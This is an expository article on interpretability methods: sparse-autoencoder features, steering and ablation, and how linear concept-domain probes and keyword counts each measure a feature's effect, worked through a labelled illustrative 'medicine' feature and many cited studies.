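# Measuring what a language-model feature represents with concept-domain probes and keyword counts

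## Features, interventions and the two measurements

In research on how language models work internally, a feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. It usually has a short label, such as "medicine" or "the Golden Gate Bridge", which is a hypothesis that still needs testing. Researchers can test it with a concept-domain probe, a linear classifier that distinguishes texts on one subject from other texts, or with a keyword count, the number of words from a fixed list that occur in a text. The two methods can produce different results for the same feature, and explaining the difference requires some knowledge of where features come from and how researchers modify them.

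### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes something from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the current position's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine each token's probability of coming next. Activations are the values that these internal vectors take on a particular text.

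The single numbers in such a vector are poor units of meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper suggests that the cause is superposition, in which a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Any one neuron then helps represent many unrelated concepts.

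A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder takes an activation vector h and computes one number per feature,

f_i = ReLU(e_i · h + b_i),

where e_i and b_i are learned and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The number f_i is the feature's activation. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions,

h ≈ b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + …

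Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the feature activations. The second penalty pushes most activations to zero on any given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained SAEs of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the rebuilt vector accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original, so the features missed up to 35% of it.

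Each feature therefore has two parts, an encoder side that determines when it is active and a decoder direction that determines what it adds. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) defines a latent (another word for an SAE feature) as this pair. It compares latents separately by their directions, by the inputs that activate them and by the changes they cause in the output.

### How a feature gets its label

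The features in an SAE have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues drew their displayed examples from the top 20 passages. Millions of features are too many to describe by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. A second model then uses each description to predict how active the feature will be on example texts, and researchers score the description by how accurate these predictions are. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses this procedure to choose features for steering.

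A label made this way describes a feature's strong activations. When Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well passages matched the labels, passages with strong activations matched well and those with weak activations matched less well. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The label is also based only on the model's input text, so the feature's effect on the output played no part in choosing it.

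### Steering and ablation

To find out what a feature does, researchers change it while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations:

h' = h + c·d

Here d is the decoder direction scaled to length one, and c is the strength, which may be negative. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, make this change at every token position in both the prompt and the generated text. The effect of a given c depends on the length of h. At the layers they steered, the average length was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, both small models, so they varied c up to 1,000 in the first and up to 10 in the second.

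A variant called clamping holds the feature's activation at a chosen value α, which is equivalent to adding (α − f)·d. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal activation, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

Ablation removes the feature's contribution, so that h' = h − f·d. When the altered vector comes from the SAE's decoder, comparing it to the model's original vector would mix the effect of removing the feature with the SAE's reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing the reconstructed vectors with and without the feature.

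The formulas imply that ablation changes nothing where f is zero, whereas steering still can. Ablating a medicine feature cannot alter a text about carpentry on which the feature was never active, but steering with it can push that text towards medicine. The result of an ablation also depends on the SAE that supplied the feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that ablating a feature tied to a single token lowers that token's logit in six models and three families of SAE, but that the same token can depend on its feature under one family and have local backup under another.

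### What activates a feature and what the feature changes

Asking what a feature represents can mean asking what activates it or what it changes in the output. Bricken and colleagues wanted the answers to both questions to be interpretable and consistent with each other. Templeton and colleagues tested the two separately, as "specificity" and "influence on behavior".

One of their features is an example of this agreement. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. These activations showed only that the feature responds to errors in code. On correct code, clamping the feature to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for a nonexistent error. On faulty code, clamping it to a large negative value made the model predict the output that correct code would have given.

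This kind of agreement seems uncommon among features not chosen for their clarity. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) drew 100 features at random from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all, and gave each feature two scores. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that rank highest under the logit lens, a technique that maps the feature's decoder direction directly to the model's output vocabulary.

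The input score uses up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. Arad and colleagues note the token in each sentence where activation peaks, and compute the fraction of these peak tokens that appear on the list of 20. For the output score they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature strongly. They take the best-ranked token from the list and compute

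P = (1 − r/|V|)·p

where r is the token's rank among all |V| tokens in the vocabulary and p its probability. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without.

Most features scored high on one measure and near zero on the other, and only a few scored high on both. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third. A feature in layer 8, whose tokens were "primary" and its variants, had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Under heavy steering, the model just repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22, with "hair" at the top of its token list, had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

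Both scores are narrow because they depend on the same 20 tokens. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both, but they may still matter to later computation without promoting the tokens on their own lists. Templeton and colleagues expected to find the more abstract features in the middle of the model. Still, the finding is enough to rule out the common shortcut of inferring a feature's effect from the texts that activate it.

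A label can also fail when the input role and the output role match. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's experiments on Llama 3.1, an open model with publicly available SAEs. Some features matched their labels. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee vocabulary in several languages, and steering it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Another, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but was active on the token "coff", in "coffins" as much as in "coffee shop". Ronge and colleagues then gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something into the ground. The next word was "coffin" without steering and "casket" with the layer 29 feature steered at −20.

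So this feature responds to a string of letters and influences the same string, whether or not the text is about coffee. The funeral sentence also shows that words can change while the subject stays the same. A count of the word "coffin" would register its disappearance, but the score from a probe for texts about funerals would presumably hardly change. Ronge and colleagues offer their cases as examples and do not estimate how many labels fail in this way.

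One successful steering run doesn't establish what a feature does at other strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a Qwen feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on its top passages, and found that increasing it made disclaimers less common. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At c = +500, it tended to replace the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At c = +1,000, it gave no disclaimers.

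### The probe and the keyword count as instruments

A concept-domain probe is itself a direction. It consists of a weight vector w and a constant b, learned from texts that people have already sorted by subject, and its score for an activation vector is w·h + b. The probe score is this number before anyone turns it into a yes or no, averaged over the tokens of a text where needed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, which puts the relation well: a probe starts from a subject and finds a direction, while an SAE finds directions first and leaves the subject to be guessed. The two also connect arithmetically. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) writes a probe's output as approximately a sum over SAE features,

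w·h ≈ Σ f_i·(w·d_i)

so each feature contributes its activation multiplied by its alignment with the probe.

A keyword count requires only a keyword list and a text, without access to the model's internals. Steering studies use keyword counts more than their terminology suggests. Arad and colleagues judge a steered feature by its "generation success", the average number of tokens from the feature's list of 20 that appear in the generated text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen sorted their Qwen texts by whether each contained any of eight nouns for mental or philosophical categories.

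Probes and keyword counts can each help test both what activates a feature and what the feature changes. Without intervening, a researcher can get evidence about what activates a feature labeled "medicine" by checking whether it is more active on texts that a medical probe scores highly, or on words from a medical list. Even a strong correlation on existing texts does not show what the feature changes. To learn that, the researcher has to steer or ablate the feature and compare probe scores or keyword counts with and without the intervention.

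When there is an intervention, we also need to specify where a probe score comes from. An internal reading takes the score from the activations during the steered or ablated run. A text reading takes it after the run, by feeding the finished text alone to the unmodified model or to a separate encoder. A keyword count uses only the finished text, so the text reading is the fair comparison.

### The illustrative medicine feature

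The running example is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. An SAE feature labelled "medicine" activates most strongly on case notes, drug leaflets and news about hospitals. A researcher takes 100 neutral prompts that do not mention health. For each prompt, the model writes one unsteered text and one steered text, each 100 tokens long. Steering adds the feature's direction at a single moderate strength that leaves the prose fluent.

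The researcher feeds each text, on its own, back to the unmodified model and scores it with a medical probe. The unsteered texts average −1.5 and the steered texts −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1.0 within each group. The probe's boundary between "other" and "medical" is zero, so the average steered text is still on the non-medical side, but it is one standard deviation closer to "medical" than the average unsteered text.

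Then the researcher counts words from a medical list, such as "patient", "diagnosis", "surgeon" and "dose". The unsteered texts contain 100 of them, or 1.0 per text, and the steered texts contain 120, or 1.2 per text, a difference that chance alone could plausibly produce. Steering the feature clearly made the writing more medical as measured by the probe score, but barely so as measured by the word count, even though both measurements used the same 200 texts.

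## Building a concept-domain probe and knowing its errors

To train a medical probe, a researcher collects one set of texts about medicine and another about other subjects. The probe can learn any difference between the two sets. If the medical texts are hospital case notes and the others are chapters of novels, abbreviations and clipped sentences distinguish the sets as well as medical content does, and the probe may give a high score to a plumber's job sheet written in the same style.

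### Choosing the texts

To avoid this, the researcher matches the two sets on genre, length and source, so that only the subject differs. Health stories are paired with other stories from the same newspapers, drug leaflets with kitchen-appliance leaflets, and encyclopaedia entries on diseases with entries on rivers. Length matters because an average over a short passage varies more than one over a long passage. All passages from one document should be in the same set, either training or test, because names and phrases peculiar to that document would otherwise inflate the test result.

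The contrast set also determines what the probe counts as "medicine". If the set contains only sport and cookery, a direction for science in general would classify medical texts almost perfectly. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) give an example of how close science and medicine are. They steered the small model Gemma-2-2B with a feature for "science" and gave it the opening "Once upon a time,". The steered model wrote about a girl with congenital heart disease, while the unsteered model wrote about a box of pencils. A contrast set for medicine should therefore include biology, chemistry and other closely related subjects.

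Researchers can also have the model write both sets. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built probes for four pairs of opposing moods, such as happy and sad, in eight open models. They gave each model the same 20 to 24 neutral questions under two system prompts, one for each mood in the pair. Both sets therefore come from the same model and answer the same questions. However, the model may exaggerate the prompted mood, and the probe may then fit the exaggeration better than ordinary text.

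### Layer, pooling and fit

A passage of 100 tokens yields 100 vectors at each layer, and the classifier takes one vector per text. The usual choice is the mean. For a linear probe it makes no difference whether one averages the vectors or the scores:

(1/T)·Σ (w·h_t + b) = w·h̄ + b

where T is the number of tokens and h̄ the mean vector. The equality fails for probabilities, and for pooling that keeps only the highest score.

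*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used the last token instead and found that it separated the classes better than the maximum over tokens did. The concepts in that paper were truthfulness and sentiment, which are properties of a complete answer or review. A generated text that stops after 100 tokens may end on "of the", so the mean looks like the safer choice for a subject domain.

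The exact layer may matter less than expected. Sadeghi and Becker chose theirs in advance, at 0.44 of the model's depth, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. In a later sweep over ten depths, their layer's AUROC, averaged over concepts, was within 0.004 of the best. For each mood, Martorell and Bianchi chose the layer that best separated 40 held-out texts. The class means at the chosen layers were 1.54 to 6.29 standard deviations apart. The best of many noisy values tends to overstate performance, so a researcher who picks a layer this way needs fresh texts for the final test.

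The choice of layer also depends on what the probe is for. Mueller and colleagues used a middle layer to detect concepts in existing sentences and the final layer to estimate what a steered model was about to write.

Logistic regression then turns the score for text i into a probability,

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h̄_i + b)))

and chooses w and b to minimise

−(1/n)·Σ [y_i·log p_i + (1 − y_i)·log(1 − p_i)] + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

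where n is the number of texts and y_i is 1 for a medical text and 0 for any other. The first part penalises confident mistakes. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. This penalty is necessary because an activation vector has thousands of dimensions and the researcher often has fewer texts than that. A flat boundary can then almost always separate the training texts perfectly, and without a penalty the weights grow without limit. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, the direction then tends towards the one with the widest margin between the classes, which depends on the few texts nearest the boundary. Researchers usually choose λ by fitting on part of the training texts and checking on the rest.

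### Testing on another source

The test corpus should come from different sources than the training corpus. A probe trained on newspapers and leaflets could be tested on distinguishing patient forums from motoring forums, or medical exam questions from law exam questions. If AUROC is high on held-out newspaper stories and much lower on forum posts, the probe relied on something about newspapers. Labelling a few hundred unsteered texts from the model under study is also worthwhile, since the probe will have to work on text of that kind. Martorell and Bianchi list a similar gap as a limitation of their study, in which probes trained on single replies scored replies deep inside ten-turn conversations.

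AUROC has a blind spot near its ceiling. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the class means in standard deviations is

d′ = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to a distance of 2.5 and one of 0.98 to 2.9, so a small difference in AUROC can hide a sizeable difference in separation.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether the probabilities are accurate. If the probe is well calibrated, then, for example, about 80% of the texts to which it assigns a probability of about 80% are medical. To check calibration, the researcher sorts the test texts into bins by predicted probability and compares each bin's average prediction with its actual share of medical texts. If the predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough, the researcher can fit two numbers,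 a and k, on held-out texts and replace each score s with a·s + k.

That correction multiplies every difference between steered and unsteered texts by a. The choice of λ has a similar effect, since a heavier penalty shrinks the weights and therefore the scores. A raw difference of "one point" therefore means little by itself, and researchers should report differences in standard deviations of the unsteered scores. In the illustrative medicine example, the standard deviation is 1.0, so the raw and standardized differences are equal.

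Calibration also depends on how common medical texts are. Suppose the illustrative probe is well calibrated for an even mix of medical and other texts, so its scores of −1.5 and −0.5 correspond to probabilities of 18% and 38%. If only one text in ten is medical, the log-odds fall by 2.2 and the probabilities become about 2% and 6%, but the difference between the two scores is still one point.

### Three places to take the reading

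An internal reading comes from the steered run itself. Mueller and colleagues, for example, changed a feature in a middle layer and measured the change in a probe's output at the last layer. This is quick because the model doesn't have to finish a text. However, steering also shifts the activations directly, which can change the probe's score whether or not the text changes (a later section covers this).

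Internal readings also depend on the surrounding context. Martorell and Bianchi asked their models to rate their own mood from 0 to 9 and read the mood probe at the start of the answer. The score shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as far. A probe score at one token can evidently reflect the kind of message before it more than the concept the probe is named after.

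A text reading avoids both problems, because neither the steering nor the prompt is present when the probe scores the text. An early case is SAE-Targeted Steering, or SAE-TS, which Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, built on a measurement of this kind. They steered Gemma-2-2B with each of the 16,384 features of an SAE and collected 896 continuations of 32 tokens per feature. They passed the texts back through the model and recorded the SAE's activations f(x) at every position. The effect of steering was the difference in averages,

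y = E_steered[f(x)] − E_unsteered[f(x)]

which gives one number for every feature in the SAE. They then learned to predict y from a steering vector, and used the prediction to design vectors with fewer side effects.

One feature in the study was active on the names of months, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. The feature turned out to be active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. Measuring everything at once also has a drawback. In the same readings, the largest change, more than three times the next, was in a feature with no clear meaning that is active on 45% of tokens. A domain probe chosen in advance gives a single number with a known meaning, but misses effects nobody thought to look for.

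The third option is a separate encoder, a model that turns text into vectors or labels. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) uses one.

The study scores steered texts by their distance from a reference set, measured with the sentence encoder Sentence-BERT, and by whether a general-purpose classifier assigns them to the target domain. Agreement between such an encoder and the model's own reading of the text is useful because the two are less likely to share quirks.

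A probe's weights work only for the model and layer whose activations it was trained on, so a second model normally gets a new probe trained on the same texts. Sadeghi and Becker instead transferred the probe w from the original model, A, to a second model, B. They fitted a linear map M from B's activations to A's on neutral text. Since w·(M·h_B) = (Mᵀ·w)·h_B, the vector Mᵀ·w can serve as the probe for B. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained directly on B, but only 65–79% of their d′. Training a new probe is therefore better when labelled texts are available.

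### Genre, source and memorised words

There is little direct evidence on how often genre misleads a domain probe. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) comes closest. It used probes restricted to a few SAE features to find candidates for steering, which produced a mixture of broad topics and specific linguistic markers, and then selected the relevant features by hand. An ordinary probe over the whole activation vector gives no short list of features to inspect, so the test on another source is more important.

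There is better-developed machinery for a different error, in which the probe memorises which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for it in 2019. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, apply them to probes for properties such as part of speech. They give every distinct word a random label, drawn with the same frequencies as the real labels, and keep that label wherever the word occurs. They then train a second probe of the same design on these labels. The labels have no meaning, so any success above guessing comes from memorising words. Subtracting gives the selectivity:

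selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

For a medical probe, the researcher can run this check token by token. In the real task, each token takes the label of its text. In the control task, each distinct word is randomly assigned the label "medical" or "other". A high control score means the probe has enough freedom to memorize a list of words and their labels, in which case the researcher should raise λ or use more text.

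Even a probe with high selectivity may respond only to vocabulary. Medical words are related to each other, unlike words in a random list. "Scalpel" and "suture" probably have similar activations, so a probe can generalise from one to the other without memorising either. Such a probe would pass the control task but work much like a weighted keyword count. Checking whether a probe responds to more than vocabulary requires training one with the keywords removed, which is one of the controls in a later section.

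### Correlated concepts

Medical texts are often gloomy, formal and full of numbers. If nearly all the medical training texts are gloomy and few of the others are, it is hard to tell from the labels alone whether a probe detects medical content or gloom. Mueller and colleagues measured how strong such a correlation must be before it does damage.

They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, so they knew the voice, tense, sentiment and domain of each. They then made positive sentiment more and more common among the science sentences in the training set. For each value of each concept, they trained a logistic probe on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and correlated its score with the true labels on test sentences in which the concepts were independent. They compared the probes with SAEs trained on the same data.

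The probes stayed accurate up to a training correlation of 0.5. Beyond that they lost accuracy, but they still did better than the SAEs until 0.9, where their accuracy dropped sharply. The results were similar when the correlated pair was past tense and passive voice. If two properties each occur in half of the texts, a correlation of 0.5 means they are both present or both absent in 75% of texts, and 0.9 means 95%. By this measure, a probe can remain accurate despite a good deal of imbalance in its corpus.

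The result is encouraging, but the sentences were short, their vocabulary was small, and only one pair of concepts was correlated at a time. A natural corpus has dozens of moderate correlations at once, and the same threshold may not apply to their sum. The practical remedy is to add the missing combinations, such as cheerful medical texts about births and recoveries and gloomy texts about bankruptcies, and to report the probe's results on these texts separately.

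Mueller and colleagues also ran every probe on every other concept. Without built-in correlations, each probe was almost perfect on its own concept and at chance on the rest. They then steered the feature most correlated with each concept, at five times its maximum activation, and computed

steering selectivity = |change in the target concept| / Σ |changes in the other concepts|

The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across SAE types and models, so the other concepts together usually moved more than the target did. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to the features, since the probes had passed their check. That is the most likely explanation, but the check used ordinary sentences. Activations under such heavy steering may be far from anything in the probes' training data, and the probes may no longer be independent there.

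### The probe direction and the difference of means

Even a probe trained on perfectly matched texts generally does not point from the average non-medical text to the average medical text. Let Δμ be the difference between the two class means and Σ_W the covariance within the classes, which records how activations vary among texts of the same class. If both classes are bell-shaped with the same covariance, the best classifying direction is

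w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹·Δμ

An invented two-dimensional example shows what the inverse does. The medical mean is one unit higher on the first coordinate and the same on the second, so Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The formula gives w = (2.78, −2.22). The second coordinate gets a large negative weight, even though the class means don't differ on it, because it varies with the first and subtracting it cancels much of the noise. AUROC rises from 0.76 along Δμ to 0.88 along w.

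Suppose the second coordinate reflects sentence length. A feature that only shortens sentences would lower that coordinate and raise the medical score without adding any medical content. The negative weight on this coordinate helps w classify natural text, but it also lets an intervention change the score for reasons unrelated to medicine.

Sadeghi and Becker tested how far apart the two directions are in practice. They computed a family of directions,

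w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹·Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects fully for the covariance, and a very large one gives back Δμ. For each direction they measured both AUROC and the effect of steering with it. To keep the comparison fair, they matched the directions by how much steering disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences.

Classification was best with λ near the average variance per dimension, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. Steering was best with λ 10 to 316 times larger, which gives a direction much closer to Δμ. The best λ differed between the two tasks in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of Δμ. For sentiment, it steered about as well as Δμ, and an intermediate direction did 27–56% better. That improvement shrank or disappeared when the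 directions were computed from texts that matched those used for steering, which suggests that part of it came from the choice of corpus.

These directions come from a formula, and a trained logistic probe can differ from them, as Sadeghi and Becker note. Still, the angle between a feature and a probe, whether small or large, is weak evidence about what the feature does. A researcher can also score the steered texts along Δμ. If the texts move along both w and Δμ, the change is more likely to concern the subject. If they move only along w, something like sentence length may explain the change and is worth checking.

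### Using a probe without an intervention

Researchers often use a probe to choose features before steering, for example by looking for features whose directions align with the medical probe or whose activity on existing texts follows its score. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tried the first method on GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, each defined by eight positive and eight negative prompts. Only seven concepts had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the concept's direction, and one of those seven features never became active in the causal test. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often that happens, and sixteen prompts give at best a rough estimate of a concept's direction.

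Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ran a larger test of whether a feature's activity on existing texts predicts the effect of editing it. They studied four pairs of a model and an SAE on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language. Their probe is simpler than a domain classifier. It fits a straight line relating the log-probability of the correct answer to the activations' score along one feature's direction at the last token of the prompt. The slope implies how much that log-probability should change when someone edits the feature. They compared this with a prediction from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small edit, and then with the result of ablating the feature.

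The gradient predicted the correct sign for 91–97% of ablations that had any effect, while the probe did so for 17–35%. The probe did worse than guessing would, but predictions of zero counted as misses, and these were common because many features were active only at earlier tokens, which this probe does not read. Averaging over positions mostly fixed this, but the probes still overstated the effects. In small steering tests, their slopes were typically more than a hundred times larger than the measured responses.

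A perfect correlation can fail to predict the effect of an edit, as a simple case from Guo and colleagues shows. Two coordinates always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate finds a slope of 1, yet editing that coordinate alone doesn't change the output. Because the two coordinates never differ in natural text, testing on more of it would not reveal the mistake. The medicine feature could likewise have no effect on the output and correlate with it only because another feature, active on the same hospital reports, does.

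For a domain probe, the corresponding gradient runs from the probe's score at a late layer back to each feature. Mueller and colleagues also selected features this way. These features had much larger effects on the probe than those selected by correlation, but slightly lower selectivity. This is expected because the method selects features that raise the score by any route. The gradient is good for shortlisting features, but they still have to be tested in the steering experiment.

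### Checking the probe with an outside judge

A probe also needs a check that is independent of its training labels. Martorell and Bianchi ran two such checks. In the first, they steered each model forwards and then backwards along the probe direction for each of 20 user messages. A separate language model saw the two replies in random order and chose the one that better expressed the mood. It picked the forward-steered reply in 63–97% of cases (median 82%, chance 50%).

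In the second test, they told the model to write in one of a pair of opposite moods, removed the instruction, and scored the reply with the probe. Replies written for the higher pole scored higher in all 32 combinations of model and mood pair, and the difference was significant in 31.

The second check is more relevant for a text reading because it tests whether the probe recognises a known difference in finished text. The first tests whether the direction can produce such a difference, and the results on truthfulness show that a good classifier may do that poorly. For a medical probe, a researcher could ask the model to answer the same questions as a nurse and as a carpenter, delete the instructions, and compare the probe's scores on the answers. To test less obvious cases, a judge who has not seen the scores could pick the more medical text from pairs of ordinary outputs, and the researcher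 could check whether the probe ranks each pair the same way.

Success with one model or concept does not guarantee success with another. In two of Martorell and Bianchi's eight models, stronger steering along the impulsivity probe did not make the judge more accurate, and in one of those two, the interest probe was the only probe to fail the instruction test.

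## Building a keyword count and knowing its errors

A keyword count requires no training, but its result depends on the words in the list, much as a probe's score depends on the texts in its corpus. A researcher who writes a medical list from memory will probably think of "doctor", "hospital" and "disease". But "doctor" also appears in novels, and medical texts contain many words that few people would think of, such as "onset" and "dosage", so it is safer to take the list from data.

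### Drawing up the list

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this to find the eight nouns they used to sort their Qwen texts. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 20 introspective questions, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical requests, such as one for a recipe, 100 times each. This produced 2,000 introspective texts and 2,000 practical ones. For every noun, they calculated the share of texts in each group that contained it. Twenty nouns occurred in at least 20% of the introspective texts and at most 5% of the practical ones. Ten of these also met stricter thresholds of 25% and 0.2%.

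The last step was a judgement about which of the ten nouns to keep. Eight stayed because they name mental or philosophical categories, such as "consciousness" and "meaning", while "nature" and "universe" were dropped as general vocabulary. At least one of the eight occurred in 81.7% of the introspective texts, compared with 88.8% for all ten. The choice made little difference to the practical texts, where 6 contained a word from the shorter list and 8 contained a word from the longer one.

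A single word can matter even more once steering begins. "Mind" appeared in 17.2% of the introspective texts, so it missed the first threshold. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then steered with a philosophy-of-mind feature strongly enough that such words appeared in recipes and repair instructions. The measured effect depended on the list. Of 45 practical texts, 25 (56%) contained a word from a strict list of four, 29 (64%) contained one of the eight, and 37 (82%) contained one of the eight or "mind". A researcher should fix the list before seeing any steered text and report the result for at least one other reasonable list.

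High frequency thresholds suit a model that keeps returning to a small vocabulary. Medicine has thousands of words, and most of them, like "scalpel", occur in few medical texts, so a 25% threshold would exclude nearly all of them. A researcher can instead rank words by how much more common they are in medical texts, using the log-odds ratio

log[(a + ½)/(A − a + ½)] − log[(b + ½)/(B − b + ½)]

where a of the A medical texts and b of the B other texts contain the word. The halves keep the result finite when a count is zero. With 1,000 texts in each group, a word in 40 medical texts and one other text scores 3.3, while a word in 300 medical texts and 100 others scores only 1.3. Words that occur in just a handful of texts can score highly by chance, so a minimum number of occurrences is still necessary. The matched corpora described for the probe are a good source, because words typical of a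 genre are then about equally common in both groups.

The list also needs testing on texts that weren't used to choose its words. The 81.7% hit rate was measured on the texts that supplied the words. On eight new introspective questions, the average hit rate without steering was 64.6%. Some of the drop may be due to the questions, one of which asked what the model would write in a journal, but a hit rate measured on the texts used to build the list is generally too high.

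The words can also come from the feature itself. To screen 50 features, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave each its own list of the nouns that occurred in at least three of the five texts that activated it most. Such a list is good for testing whether steering changes the vocabulary that the label came from, but less suitable for testing whether the label is right, since the list and the label share a source. Searching for a medicine feature by matching a medical list against the tokens that activate each feature most has the same limitation. It is a quick way to make a shortlist, but a search for "coffee" would have accepted the feature labelled "references to coffee" that also responded to "coffins".

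### Matching words in the text

Before counting, a program should reduce each word to its lemma, or dictionary form, so that "doses" counts as "dose" and "diagnoses" as "diagnosis". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, for this step, and note that searching for strings of letters is not equivalent to it. A search for "organ" would also match "organise".

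They also counted only nouns and names. This removes some ambiguity, because "patient" then counts in "the patient slept" but not in "a patient teacher". However, it would also exclude medical words such as "surgical" and "inject", so a medical list should probably include verbs and adjectives and record each entry's part of speech.

Some medical terms consist of several ordinary words. "Blood pressure" and "side effect" are medical, but "pressure" and "effect" on their own usually aren't. The program should look for the longest phrases first and join each into a single unit. "Heart attack" then counts once, and the researcher can decide separately whether "heart" belongs on the list.

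Part of speech can't resolve every ambiguity, since words like "operation", "culture" and "ward" are nouns in both their medical and other senses. The simplest remedy is to read a sample of the matches in non-medical texts and drop any word that mostly has another meaning there. General words can also produce false matches, even when they are relevant. The list for Gemma-2-2B included "human", "feeling" and "experience", and 5.0% of that model's practical texts contained a listed word, compared with 0.3% for Qwen. Those general words are a likely reason for the difference.

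### Choosing what to count

The simplest measure is the share of texts that contain at least one listed word. A researcher can also count occurrences of listed words per 100 tokens, or distinct listed words in each text. These measures can give quite different impressions of the same texts.

In the illustrative medicine example, the rate is 1.0 hit per 100 tokens without steering and 1.2 with it. If hits occurred independently of each other, the shares of texts with any hit would be 1 − e^(−1.0) = 63% and 1 − e^(−1.2) = 70%. In real text, hits cluster, because a text that mentions a surgeon is likely to mention a patient too. If the 100 unsteered hits were spread over 20 texts, with five in each, only 20% of texts would have a hit, but the rate would still be 1.0.

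The any-hit share also rises with length. Under the same assumption of independence, texts twice as long would have a hit in 86% of cases instead of 63%. On the three introspective questions that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used for steering, every unsteered Gemma text already contained a listed word, so the share was at 100% and no intervention could have increased it. The measure works best for something a text does once, such as refusing a request.

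The number of hits per 100 tokens has no such ceiling in practice, but repetition inflates it. If one steered text repeated "patient" 20 extra times, that would account for the illustrative difference between 100 and 120 hits. Counting distinct words prevents this. For a subject domain, the rate is the natural main measure, with the number of distinct words reported beside it.

### Adding up probabilities

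A researcher with access to the model doesn't have to wait for it to write a listed word. At each position t, the researcher can add up the next-token probabilities of all tokens v on the list L:

m_t = Σ p(v | preceding text), summed over v in L

If the model samples directly from these probabilities, the expected number of listed tokens in a text equals the expected sum of m_t over its positions. The sum is less noisy than the count, because a position where "surgeon" was likely contributes even if the model wrote something else. The equality fails when the model always writes its most probable token, because a word's probability can then rise from 0.1% to 0.8% without the word ever appearing. Models also split many words into pieces, and researchers often use the first piece, which may begin unrelated words too.

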